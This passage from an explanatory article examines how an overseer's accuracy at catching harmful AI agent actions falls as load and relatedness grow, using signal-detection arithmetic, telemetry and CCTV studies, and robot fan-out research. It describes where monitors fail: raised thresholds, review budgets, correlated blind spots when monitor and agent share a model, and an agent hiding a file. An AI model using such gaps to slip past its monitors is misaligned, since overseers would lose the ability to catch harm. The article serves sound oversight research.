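# How monitoring accuracy changes as one overseer watches more, and more related, AI agents

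## What accuracy, load and relatedness mean

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Companies run agents in groups, and the groups are growing. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a single task in 2026. Each group needs an *overseer* that watches the agents and can raise an alarm or step in. The overseer may be a person or a *monitor*, which is an automated overseer, usually a second language model that reads the record of an agent's run (its *transcript*) and scores what the agent did.

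How often an overseer gets things right could change with load and relatedness. *Load* is the number of agents, screens, vehicles or transcripts that one overseer watches in a given period. *Relatedness* is how much the agents have in common, such as a task, a model, an operator or a cause of failure. The two tend to grow together, because the cheapest way to get more agents is to start more copies of the same one. A study that finds lower accuracy in a bigger fleet may therefore be measuring the effect of load, relatedness or both.

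### Measuring accuracy

The percentage of correct judgements is close to useless when harm is rare. If one action in ten thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Researchers therefore split accuracy into separate measures. The *hit rate*, also called recall, is the share of real problems the overseer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items the overseer flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real problems, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all watched items that are real problems. The *review budget* is the number of flags somebody can examine properly in a given period.

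One more quantity separates how well an overseer can see from how readily it raises an alarm. Many monitors give every item a suspicion score and flag whatever lands above a threshold. Picture the scores of harmless items as one bell curve and the scores of harmful items as another, further to the right. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If both curves are normal and equally wide, then

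d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher threshold lowers both rates and leaves d′ where it was.

Suppose 200 agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, and reviewers have just enough time to check them all. The fleet then grows to 2,000 agents, which perform a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, while the number of reviewers stays the same. At the same threshold, the monitor raises 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers can now check roughly one flag in ten, so if they pick at random, they see about 9 of the 100 harmful actions.

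The operator can instead raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, which is equivalent to reading only the highest-scoring flags. This monitor's d′ is z(90%) − z(1%), or 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, z is −3.09, so the z-score of the hit rate is 3.61 − 3.09 = 0.52, and the hit rate falls from 90% to about 70%.

| | Harmful actions | True flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
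|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 agents | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 agents, old threshold | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 agents, stricter threshold | 100 | 70 | 1,000 | 30 | 6.5% |

The monitor is no worse than before, but it now misses 30 harmful actions a day. With the same tenfold fleet and the old threshold, it would miss 10. Precision has risen sevenfold, so a reviewer who sees only the flags might conclude that monitoring had improved. To keep the 90% hit rate, the operator would need a monitor with a d′ of about 4.4. These figures depend on the far tails of two normal distributions, where real scores may behave differently, so the 70% hit rate is an illustration, and the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

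*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) already made the base-rate half of this argument, using the example of a small computer installation with one security officer. The installation produces a million audit records a day and faces two break-in attempts, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every attempt would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

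That last claim goes beyond the arithmetic, because a reviewer may have time for every flag and still learn to let flagged items through without proper checks. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to support it and relied on research about control rooms in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He also expected the base rate to fall over time, because faster computers produce more records while the number of attackers grows more slowly. The worked example above holds the base rate constant, which is a more optimistic assumption.

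### How load lowers accuracy

A larger fleet can lead to more misses through a stricter threshold and, more obviously, by dividing the overseer's attention. An overseer with twice the agents has half the time for each, and may skim or skip. Harmful and harmless behaviour then become harder to tell apart, so d′ itself falls.

A sound judgement can also arrive too late. *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, an undated RAND study, treats the supervisor as the service counter in a waiting line, and *A Production Function for Organizations Doing Case Work* (1982) uses average delay to measure a supervised organisation's quality. In the simplest queuing model of this kind, requests arrive at random and the overseer takes a varying time over each. If the overseer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to finished answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. If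 an overseer can handle ten requests an hour and each agent sends one an hour, the average is 12 minutes with five agents and an hour with nine. Delay rises slowly at first and then very steeply, which is also why waiting matters so much to *fan-out*, the number of robots that one operator can run. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, raises the same concern for AI agents. It lists timely intervention as one of four components of effective oversight, along with sufficient observation of what the system does.

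A fall in the hit rate is not enough to tell which of these has happened. If the false-alarm rate falls too, the overseer may only have become stricter about raising an alarm, and calculating d′ will show whether it has also become worse at telling problems from normal behaviour. Delay changes neither rate unless the experimenter sets a deadline and counts late alarms as misses. The right remedy depends on the cause. More reviewers would let the operator in the example restore the old threshold, but they would not help a monitor that reads less accurately as it is given more transcripts.

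### Three kinds of relatedness

Agents may share a task, such as fixing bugs in the same code base, or a body of evidence, as when ten transcripts describe one incident from different sides. Once an overseer has learned from the first agent what normal work looks like, they should judge the next one better. This *transferable context* also makes an unusual agent easier to spot. Two transcripts can together reveal what neither shows alone, for instance when one agent hides a file and another uses it. But agents that work on the same thing affect one another, so the overseer has to follow their interactions as well as each agent's work. The overseer may also mistake agreement among ten agents for ten independent confirmations when nine of them copied the first.

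Agents may share a cause of failure. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and agents with different models can still depend on the same faulty tool or the same badly written instruction. A shared cause can help a great deal, because an overseer who finds a fault in one agent can look for it in all the others. Whether it helps depends on whether the overseer's misses are independent. Suppose ten agents commit the same fault and the overseer's hit rate for it is 70%. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the overseer misses all ten is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million. If the overseer either catches this kind of fault every time or misses it every time, the chance is 30%, even though the average hit rate is the same. A kind of fault that the overseer misses every time it occurs is a *shared blind spot*. A common cause can also produce many faults at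 the same moment, which may exceed a review capacity that is sufficient for the daily average.

The monitor may also resemble the agents, most obviously when the same language model does the work and checks it. Such a monitor may follow the agent's reasoning more easily and have a better idea of what the agent can do. But if the agent deletes a database because it misunderstands a command, a monitor with the same misunderstanding will see nothing wrong in the transcript. *Error correlation* measures how much more often two judges err on the same items than chance would predict. A monitor with an excellent hit rate on faults in general can still have a poor one on faults made by an agent that runs on the same model.

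### Span of control in management theory

Managers debated load long before AI agents existed, using the term *span of control* mostly for the number of people who report to one superior. For questions of accuracy, it is more useful to define the term more strictly, as the largest load at which an overseer still meets a stated standard of accuracy or speed. Very little of the management literature states such a standard.

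The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that an average brain can handle "from three to six other brains", with groups of three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom. The consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to justify the rule mathematically in *Relationship in Organization* (1937), first published in 1933. He argued that a superior with n subordinates must manage n direct relationships, n(n − 1) relationships among the subordinates, and n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) with the groups they can form. Four subordinates give a total of 44 relationships, five give 100, and twelve give 24,708. Graicunas concluded that nobody should supervise more than five people, and most probably only four, except in routine work.

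The number of relationships does grow as subordinates are added, but Graicunas did not really derive his limit of four. He assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships among subordinates and 28 with groups, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. He also allowed an exception, which has held up better than the limit. When one subordinate's work does not affect another's, most of the extra relationships disappear and a superior can control more people. His example was a wartime divisional general with six direct subordinates, three of whom ran uniform infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

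Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, collected similar exceptions from other writers of the period for the US Army War College. Lyndall Urwick set the ceiling at five or six subordinates "whose work interlocks". Luther Gulick thought that one person could perhaps direct several score workers if their work was routine and homogeneous, but only a few if it was varied. Together, these suggest that one person can supervise more subordinates when they do the same sort of work, but fewer when they depend on each other's work. A fleet of AI agents can easily have both properties. The aerospace company Lockheed included similarity of work as one of several factors in a points system for setting spans, which gave a middle manager between 4 and 11 subordinates.

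Fixed limits on span of control lost credibility after Herbert Simon's 1946 essay *The Proverbs of Administration*, in which he attacked the field's accepted principles, including the small span, as ambiguous and contradictory. Firms had not followed these limits in practice either. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, cite Joan Woodward's study of British industrial firms, where chief executives had a median span of six, but first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50, and some had 90. Gallup estimates that US managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024.

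Meier and Bohte also tested Gulick's idea on 678 Texas school districts over four years. Districts with a more varied mix of occupations, such as teachers, aides and support staff, had fewer teachers per administrator. That fits the claim that similarity widens the span, although districts with a greater variety of teaching programmes had slightly wider spans, which Meier and Bohte attributed to specialist teachers needing less supervision. Wider spans also went with somewhat better test scores. These are correlations between staffing ratios and school results. They describe the spans that districts choose, and the study did not count how many problems administrators noticed or missed. Davenport's recent suggestion that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten AI agents is, like Hamilton's rule, an experienced person's estimate with no error rate.

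### Ray's model of supervised AI teams

Some management research carries over to agents. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, used it to reorganise a team of mathematical agents and raised the solve rate on 23 hard problems from 35%, for agents working independently, to 78%. That result concerns the team's performance rather than its supervision. The closest thing to a theory of supervision is Ray's (2025) economic model in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*.

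In the model, a designer hires n identical agents and pays them according to a noisy signal of their combined effort. The noise has variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the general difficulty of measurement and G rises faster and faster with n. Noise makes pay risky, and the designer has to compensate the agents for that risk because they dislike it. At some point, the extra compensation required by the noise from adding another agent exceeds what that agent contributes. Ray proves that the best team size falls as measurement gets harder. When G is a power of n, the strength of the agents' rewards stays the same and only team size changes. With G(n) = n², for example, a fourfold increase in σ² halves the best team size. Ray then adds a supervisor that can spend resources to reduce the noise, and supervisors with lower monitoring costs get larger teams.

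Ray's model assumes that accuracy declines as one supervisor watches more agents, so it can't be cited as proof of the decline. Ray justifies the assumption that G increases by the difficulty of coordinating and assessing many agents that learn on their own. He also assumes that the variance of the total error grows faster than in proportion to n, which is the rate it would follow if the supervisor made a separate, independent error about each agent. Faster growth requires something more, such as errors that tend to go in the same direction for all the agents, so what the model presents as an effect of size may include a form of relatedness. The model can't be used to separate the two, since the agents are identical throughout and the only simulations trace how its own equations behave. It also has no hit rate or false-alarm rate, because its supervisor estimates how much the team produced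 and never has to pick out the one agent that did something harmful.

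## People watching more heart monitors and more camera screens

Ray's model assumes that a supervisor becomes less accurate as the team grows. Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers have tested this. In *telemetry*, patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm wear a transmitter that sends their electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, to a central bank of screens. In many hospitals a *monitor watcher*, usually a technician or nurse, sits at the screens and calls the ward when something looks wrong. One patient's cardiac arrest doesn't make another's more likely, and knowing one patient's usual rhythm is not much help in reading the next, so adding patients raises the load while relatedness stays close to zero.

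### The telemetry trial

When Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) ran the randomised trial reported in *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*, hospitals had no guidelines on how many patients one person could safely monitor. The trial assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients each for four hours in a laboratory. Their screens showed recorded electrocardiograms from real patients, plus one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation during the session. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping blood, which kills the patient within minutes unless somebody intervenes. Participants also did other parts of the job, such as documenting events and phoning them in. The main outcome was how long they took to report the fibrillation.

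Response times rose with load, and the increase was statistically significant. The researchers set a goal of responding in under 20 seconds, and participants with 48 patients missed it significantly more often than those at any other load. Participants also handled less urgent events worse as load increased.

Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, cite the trial as evidence that people responsible for more than 40 patients are significantly slower to identify serious arrhythmias. That cutoff is slightly too precise, because the next load tested after 40 was 48 and any threshold could lie anywhere between the two. Each group also had only eight or nine people, who each faced one fibrillation, and a trial that small could easily fail to detect a real difference between 16 patients and 40.

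A fixed deadline can also make a steady slowdown look sudden. Suppose the average response time rises by 2 seconds at each step, from 8 seconds with 16 patients to 16 seconds with 48, and individual times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The share of responses slower than 20 seconds is then about 0.1%, 0.6%, 2%, 7% and 16% at the five loads. The average slows by the same amount at every step, but a small trial that counted missed deadlines would probably find a problem only at 48 patients.

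The trial is still the best evidence in this area that load itself does harm, because it assigned participants to loads at random. However, it measured performance on the whole job, and more patients mean more events to write up and more phone calls. A watcher may therefore report a fibrillation late because they were busy with another patient, even if they can still read a trace just as well. Such a delay is closer to queueing than to a fall in d′, and response times alone can't separate the two. The participants also knew they were in a study, and the emergency was always real within the simulation.

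### Watchers in working hospitals

Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms*, counted every telemetry alert outside intensive care at a 545-bed hospital over two months. Two watchers shared an average of 66 patients, or about 33 each, and a maximum of 96, or 48 each. The software generated 20,775 alerts, about one every four minutes, and the watchers intercepted 18,051 of them (87%) before they reached a nurse.

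The 87% measures how much work the watchers took off the nurses, not how often the watchers were right, because nobody independently checked each decision. The hospital gave watchers only 15 seconds to stop an alert for a suspected lethal heart rhythm, 30 seconds for an extreme heart rate and 60 for a loose lead or a low battery. After that, the system texted the nurse automatically. An alert may therefore have reached a nurse because the watcher thought it looked serious or because time ran out. Watchers stopped about 97% of the alerts for a fast or slow heartbeat but only 74% of the 6,954 for suspected lethal rhythms, which left 1,784 for the nurses.

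None of those 6,954 alerts led to a call for the resuscitation team. As far as Palchaudhuri and colleagues could tell, the alerts for lethal rhythms were all false, so a hit rate can't be calculated. The laboratory trial was unusual by comparison, because its participants faced a genuine fibrillation within four hours. The hospital's watchers saw 498 fibrillation alerts in two months, apparently all false. Someone with that experience might well be slower to believe the next alert.

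A hit rate is available for a larger service run by the Cleveland Clinic, where each technician watches up to 48 patients. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the service monitored 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. Emergency teams went to 3,243 patients, of whom 979 had shown a change in heart rhythm or rate within the previous hour. The technicians had detected and correctly reported 772 of those changes, or 79%.

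The service had no comparison group with a lighter load, so its results can't show whether 24 patients per technician would have raised the 79%. The figure also leaves out any deterioration that didn't end in an emergency call. The technicians had help, too. Lead technicians supervised them on site, and the Cleveland Clinic explains that physicians had to justify each telemetry order against standard criteria. Such a rule reduces the load by excluding patients who don't need to be watched.

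A lighter load does not guarantee better results for patients either. *Does your telemetry unit need a monitor watcher?* compares 1,185 patients on a 26-bed cardiac unit during a nine-month period when a nurse watched all 26 monitors with 1,198 patients during a period when nobody had that job. Most patient outcomes did not differ. Palchaudhuri and colleagues cite other research from the 1990s in which a dedicated watcher improved the accuracy of arrhythmia detection, so detection may have improved here too without the information reaching the bedside in time to affect outcomes.

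For *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) staged critical arrhythmias in two units at each of three hospitals, timing the monitor watchers in 62 tests and the care units in 128. The study's registry entry, hosted by Veeva, gives a range of 16 to 72 patients per watcher in practice. The researchers varied the watchers' workload, but the effects they highlight mostly concern later steps in the response. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier and faster when the monitoring station was on the same unit as the patients. Surprisingly, they were also faster when an intermediary passed messages from watcher to nurse than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly. Experience made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they could only partly isolate each factor because hospitals differ in many ways at once.

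Sandau and Funk describe a case in which a technician in another part of the hospital saw that a 78-year-old patient's heart was slowing and phoned her ward several minutes before she was found without a pulse. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the technician waited on hold and watched the trace go flat. He called again and nobody answered. He wondered whether the staff were already with her, or whether the flat trace was false. The patient died. The technician had detected the problem in time and the failure came afterward, so a study that counted only detections would have scored this case as a success. Sandau and Funk argue that a remote watcher needs information about the patient to judge whether an alarm is valid, and the technician could not get that information from his screen.

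### Time on watch

People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch, even when their load stays the same. This effect is called the *vigilance decrement*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a single pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report an occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

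The telemetry trial separated the effect of load from that of watch length by giving every group the same four hours, so a longer watch can't explain why the participants with 48 patients did worst. People may still tire faster with 48 patients than with 16, which would widen the gap late in a shift. The trial can't show whether this happens, because each participant had only one fibrillation to detect. On a very quiet watch, a few more patients might instead slow the decline by giving a bored watcher enough to do.

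*Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead held the load fixed at 36 patients and followed 12 technicians for an hour. Their performance did not change significantly over the hour, although their ratings of their own workload rose from 38 to 64 on a 100-point scale. This is weak evidence against a vigilance decrement, because an hour is short for people who commonly work 12-hour shifts and accuracy was too low to fall much further. The technicians responded correctly only 52% of the time, with a d′ of 0.477. An overseer with the same d′ and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only about 21% of real problems. The technicians were also reluctant to raise an alarm.

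Their reaction times depended greatly on the kind of alert. On average, they recognised urgent alerts, which came with a sound, in 9 seconds, and two less urgent kinds with sound in 35 and 39 seconds. They took 13 minutes to recognise advisory alerts, which appeared only on the screen.

This complicates any fixed limit on patients per watcher, because a limit based on the most conspicuous failures will be too high for the quiet ones. A load of 36 patients is below the point at which missed goals rose sharply in the telemetry trial, and it seems manageable for loud, urgent alerts. But the technicians were already doing badly on silent alerts at that load, and finding out how few patients they could have handled well would take a study with several loads.

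### More screens on the wall

Camera operators often work without alarms. In hospitals that use video to prevent falls, one technician watches 6 to 15 patients at once, according to the review *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*. Loads in security work are much larger. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites a survey of 11 control rooms with 27 to 520 cameras per operator.

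In the best-known experiment, by Tickner and Poulton in 1973, people watched pictures of a prison on several screens at once and tried to spot suspicious events. Stainer and colleagues report that the viewers detected 83% of events with 4 screens, 84% with 9 and 64% with 16. Accuracy fell only after the second increase in screens, even though that increase was proportionally smaller than the first.

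Spare capacity at light loads would produce this shape. Suppose an operator can keep up with about 12 screens, catches 84% of events on those and sees nothing on the rest. The hit rate would stay at 84% up to 12 screens, then fall to 63% at 16, very close to the measured figure, and to 42% at 24. Three measurements can't establish this account, because many other curves fit them and the decline could start anywhere between 9 and 16 screens. But if something like it is true, good accuracy with few screens doesn't show how near the limit is. Response time may be the better early sign, because in the telemetry trial it rose with load even though missed goals stood out only at 48 patients.

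Although the detection rate drops with more screens, the number of detections rises. If each screen shows one incident, an operator with 9 screens catches about 7.6 and misses 1.4, while an operator with 16 screens catches about 10.2 and misses 5.8. Misses therefore increase about fourfold. The seven extra screens add only about 2.7 detections, or 38% of the added incidents. Whether the larger wall is worthwhile depends on whether anyone would otherwise watch those seven cameras, since incidents on an unwatched camera go undetected.

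A second study, by Wallace, Diffley and colleagues in 1997, is harder to use because later authors disagree about what it measured. Stainer and colleagues cite it as a test in which people detected fewer targets as the number of town-centre scenes increased, but Tatler (2021), in *Searching in CCTV*, cites it as a measure of operators' confidence in their own detection. Confidence does fall as operators watch more screens. In interviews that Wallace and Diffley published in 1998, half of the operators felt comfortable with up to four screens, and 82% were confident only up to 16.

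Both lines of work informed guidelines that, as Tatler explains, allow one operator at most 16 camera feeds, or nine if the pictures contain a lot of movement. The limit of nine has better support. A limit of 16 is an odd choice if accuracy is the aim, because Tickner and Poulton's participants missed more than a third of events at that load.

### How operators choose where to look

Camera operators may spend little time watching their wall of screens. Stainer and colleagues put eye-trackers on two operators in a Scottish police control room, where about 100 cameras fed a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a *spot monitor*, a screen that could show any one camera. The researchers recorded each operator for 15 minutes in each of three shifts: morning, afternoon and night. Both operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at the spot monitor in every session, and one never looked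 at the wall in two of the three.

When an operator has 100 cameras and one screen, most of the skill must lie in choosing which camera to watch. The operators looked closely at nightclubs at night and seldom in the middle of the morning. In an experiment that Stainer and colleagues also describe, Howard and colleagues showed people four clips at once and found that they looked at whichever seemed most suspicious. Training seems to matter less once an operator has chosen a camera, since other studies found that untrained people watching a single clip could predict whether an encounter would turn violent as well as trained operators could.

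This is a sensible way to handle more screens than anyone can watch, and it changes the kind of error that a larger load produces. Operators who looked at everything more briefly would miss some incidents everywhere, whereas operators who follow their expectations will do well where trouble is common and may miss almost all of it where trouble is rare. A second operator might not catch what the first one misses. The two in the Scottish control room made their most similar choices at night, and one had trained the other, so they could easily have had the same blind spots. But nobody counted the incidents they missed, and 90 minutes of recordings from two people is too little evidence to tell.

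### Whether related views help

Camera feeds are more related to each other than heart patients are, because a suspect can walk from one camera's view into another's and two car parks attract the same kinds of crime. For this reason, several guides recommend that control rooms show feeds from neighbouring places next to each other. Tatler cites two experiments that tested this arrangement, by Harris and colleagues (2008) and Stedmon and colleagues (2011). Neither found any benefit in accuracy or speed, whether people were following a suspect or looking for suspicious behaviour.

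However, those experiments used only six screens. In Tickner and Poulton's results, people did no worse with nine screens than with four, so six may have been too few for a better layout to help. Neither study tested the same layouts with both 6 and 20 screens, which would show whether relatedness starts to help once the load is too high.

Tatler tried grouping by type of scene instead. Participants searched for a particular picture among 27 still images, in three categories, from police cameras in one Scottish city. They found it faster when each category had its own part of the wall. People who had not been told about the grouping benefited only when gaps separated the pictures, while those who knew about it benefited either way. The task resembles an operator's response to a radio call that names a location, but it is rather different from noticing an incident that nobody has reported.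 Tatler measured search time, and participants had no incidents to detect.

*On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2017) tested the opposite possibility, that mixing unrelated scenes makes each of them harder to watch, and found no evidence of it. Participants saw street photographs flicker on and off while one object, such as a van or a chimney, appeared and disappeared, and they had up to four and a half minutes to find it. More scenes made the task harder, but it didn't matter whether the four quarters of a display came from the same scene or from different ones. A single scene was just as hard as several when it contained as much visual information. The content of the change mattered a great deal, with people noticing the removal of an important object among nine scenes faster than the removal of a marginal one among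 four.

In the change-detection task, participants who knew in advance which scene would change did as well with several scenes as with one. An experienced operator's familiarity with an area might help in the same way, though less, but none of these experiments compared operators who knew the area with equally skilled operators who didn't. The cue in the task was always right, whereas an operator's guess about where crime will happen is sometimes wrong. Tatler's third experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of a wrong guess. He made one category of scene a more frequent target than the others, and grouping then helped most with that category. He found no statistical evidence that people became slower at finding the less frequent targets.

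## One operator directing many robots

A robot that has run out of instructions or driven into a dead end does nothing useful until somebody helps it, whereas heart patients and car parks carry on whether or not anybody is watching them. The operator of a robot team therefore has to divide attention between watching and helping. Researchers have mostly studied the helping, and their standard measure is *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can keep working.

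### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich start from the idea that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. *Neglect time* is how long the robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below a minimum chosen by the experimenter. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring its effectiveness back up.

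Each robot goes through a cycle of one neglect time and one interaction time, and needs the operator only during the interaction. It therefore takes up a share of the operator's time equal to interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time). The operator has no time left when the shares of all the robots add up to 1. For identical robots, that happens at

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

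Suppose each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Each robot takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or a fifth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The operator helps each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

More capable robots need less of the operator's time. In a search-and-rescue task described in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 1.66 with robots that could not plan for themselves and 2.30 with robots that could. Those figures imply that each robot took about 60% of the operator's time without planning and 43% with it, which left just enough time for a second robot.

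The "+ 1" in the formula assumes that a robot keeps working while the operator attends to it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood contrast a car, which moves almost the whole time somebody is steering it, with a factory robot, which stands still while somebody sets it up. If the robots in the example stop during their 15 seconds of attention, the operator can still look after five, but only four are working at any moment.

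The formula also leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could direct at most three robots, because a fourth would raise the busy time to 80%.

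### Robots that wait

Real robots don't take turns so neatly. Two may need help at once, and one of them has to queue. An operator may also not notice that a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each robot in the example waits an average of 15 seconds, fan-out drops from 5 to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four identical simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did one session with 7 such events and another with 13. Three people used each of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to one with a system that armed and fired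 weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting came from operators not noticing problems. Such waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for the interaction. Their share of all waiting rose from 63% in the easier sessions to 72% in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays in the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, and it fell least with the most automated display.

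One display, meant to protect operators' attention, highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. In the harder sessions, their aircraft waited significantly longer with unnoticed problems than those under the most automated display.

Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Every participant directed four aircraft, so the fall in capacity is a prediction from the formula, and nobody tested whether performance would break down at the predicted number. Waiting times should also grow with the number of aircraft, so a delay measured with four probably underestimates the delay with eight.

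### Misjudging how long a robot can be left

Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time in advance by putting simulated robots in random places, giving them random goals and timing how long they made progress alone. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming, and that they set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

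Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. Interactions are therefore slower with a larger team, so a fan-out calculated from a small team will be too high for a larger one. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users got diminishing returns beyond about eight robots in a simulated search, although some other tasks show no such plateau.

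Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets worse. In their experiment, the two most common older formulas overestimated people's actual fan-out, and their new formula was more accurate.

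In the earlier example, a robot can work alone for 60 seconds, and misjudging that time in either direction leaves fewer robots working. An operator who thinks a robot can manage only 30 seconds returns too soon and has time for three robots instead of five. An operator who thinks it can manage two minutes returns too late. Each of the five robots then works for 75 seconds out of every 135, even if it keeps working while the operator helps it, so on average fewer than three are working at a time.

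*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a game the group built to study such questions. A player sends identical simulated robots to collect keys and open locks before time runs out, and estimates how long each robot will work alone. In the first version, the player can't watch the robots continuously and sees only projected paths and countdowns based on those estimates, while the program counts the active robots every second. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the new formula's advantage in a less predictable environment. All this evidence comes from simulations, where the robots' real abilities are much easier to calculate than outdoors.

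### Better scheduling and larger teams

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Using mathematics and simulations, Mau found that the maximum team size is always at least the fan-out. When task lengths vary or the robots differ, fan-out is a lower bound on the number of robots an operator can manage.

The order in which the operator helps robots is part of the explanation. If one robot needs 5 seconds of attention and another needs 60, helping the quick one first makes the other wait 5 seconds, while the reverse order makes the quick one wait a minute. Mau's scheduling method, which aims to get robots working by themselves again sooner, reduced downtime in simulations and let the robots cover an area much faster than helping them first come, first served. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) also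 used simulations to plan a supervisor's visits to robots well ahead, and its method finished the task faster than the four alternatives at every level of robot autonomy.

The meaning of "maximum" explains the rest. In the table below, a robot stands still while it waits for the operator and while the operator helps it. The first row uses fixed times of 60 and 15 seconds. In the other rows, the times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with those averages, and the operator helps robots in the order they began waiting.

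| | Operator busy | Robots working, on average | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 robots, fixed times | 100% | 4.0 | 0 seconds |
| 5 robots, varying times | 80% | 3.2 | 19 seconds |
| 8 robots, varying times | 97% | 3.9 | 49 seconds |

Random variation makes robots queue at some moments and leaves the operator idle at others. Three extra robots fill most of the idle time and get more work done, so the operator has room for a team larger than five. But each robot now waits two and a half times as long. That may be acceptable for robots surveying a field, because the team covers more ground, but not for an aircraft drifting into a threat area or a driverless car stopped in traffic.

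### The DARPA swarm exercise

With interactions of 15 seconds, a fan-out of 100 would require each robot to work alone for almost 25 minutes. The small drones used in OFFSET, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, have batteries that last 10 to 20 minutes. Even so, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from the programme's final field exercise, in November 2021, on an army training ground built to look like a town.

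One commander at a time directed drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset, without being able to see the actual robots. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases. The commander started each phase, followed its progress and ordered extra tasks, such as surveying a particular building. When robots blocked each other for a long time, the commander could nudge them or send them home.

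The software picked suitable robots near each task, and the robots planned their own routes, avoided obstacles, tried to clear blockages and flew home when their batteries ran low. They also read coded markers that stood for hazards, people and intelligence. The commander was the only person directing the swarm, but others changed the batteries and acted as safety spotters, and a team member sometimes told the commander which tasks to order.

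Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise in the room. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377, or about 3%, were above the overload threshold. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Overload was much more common when visitors came to watch and the team launched everything it could, with 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes above the threshold.

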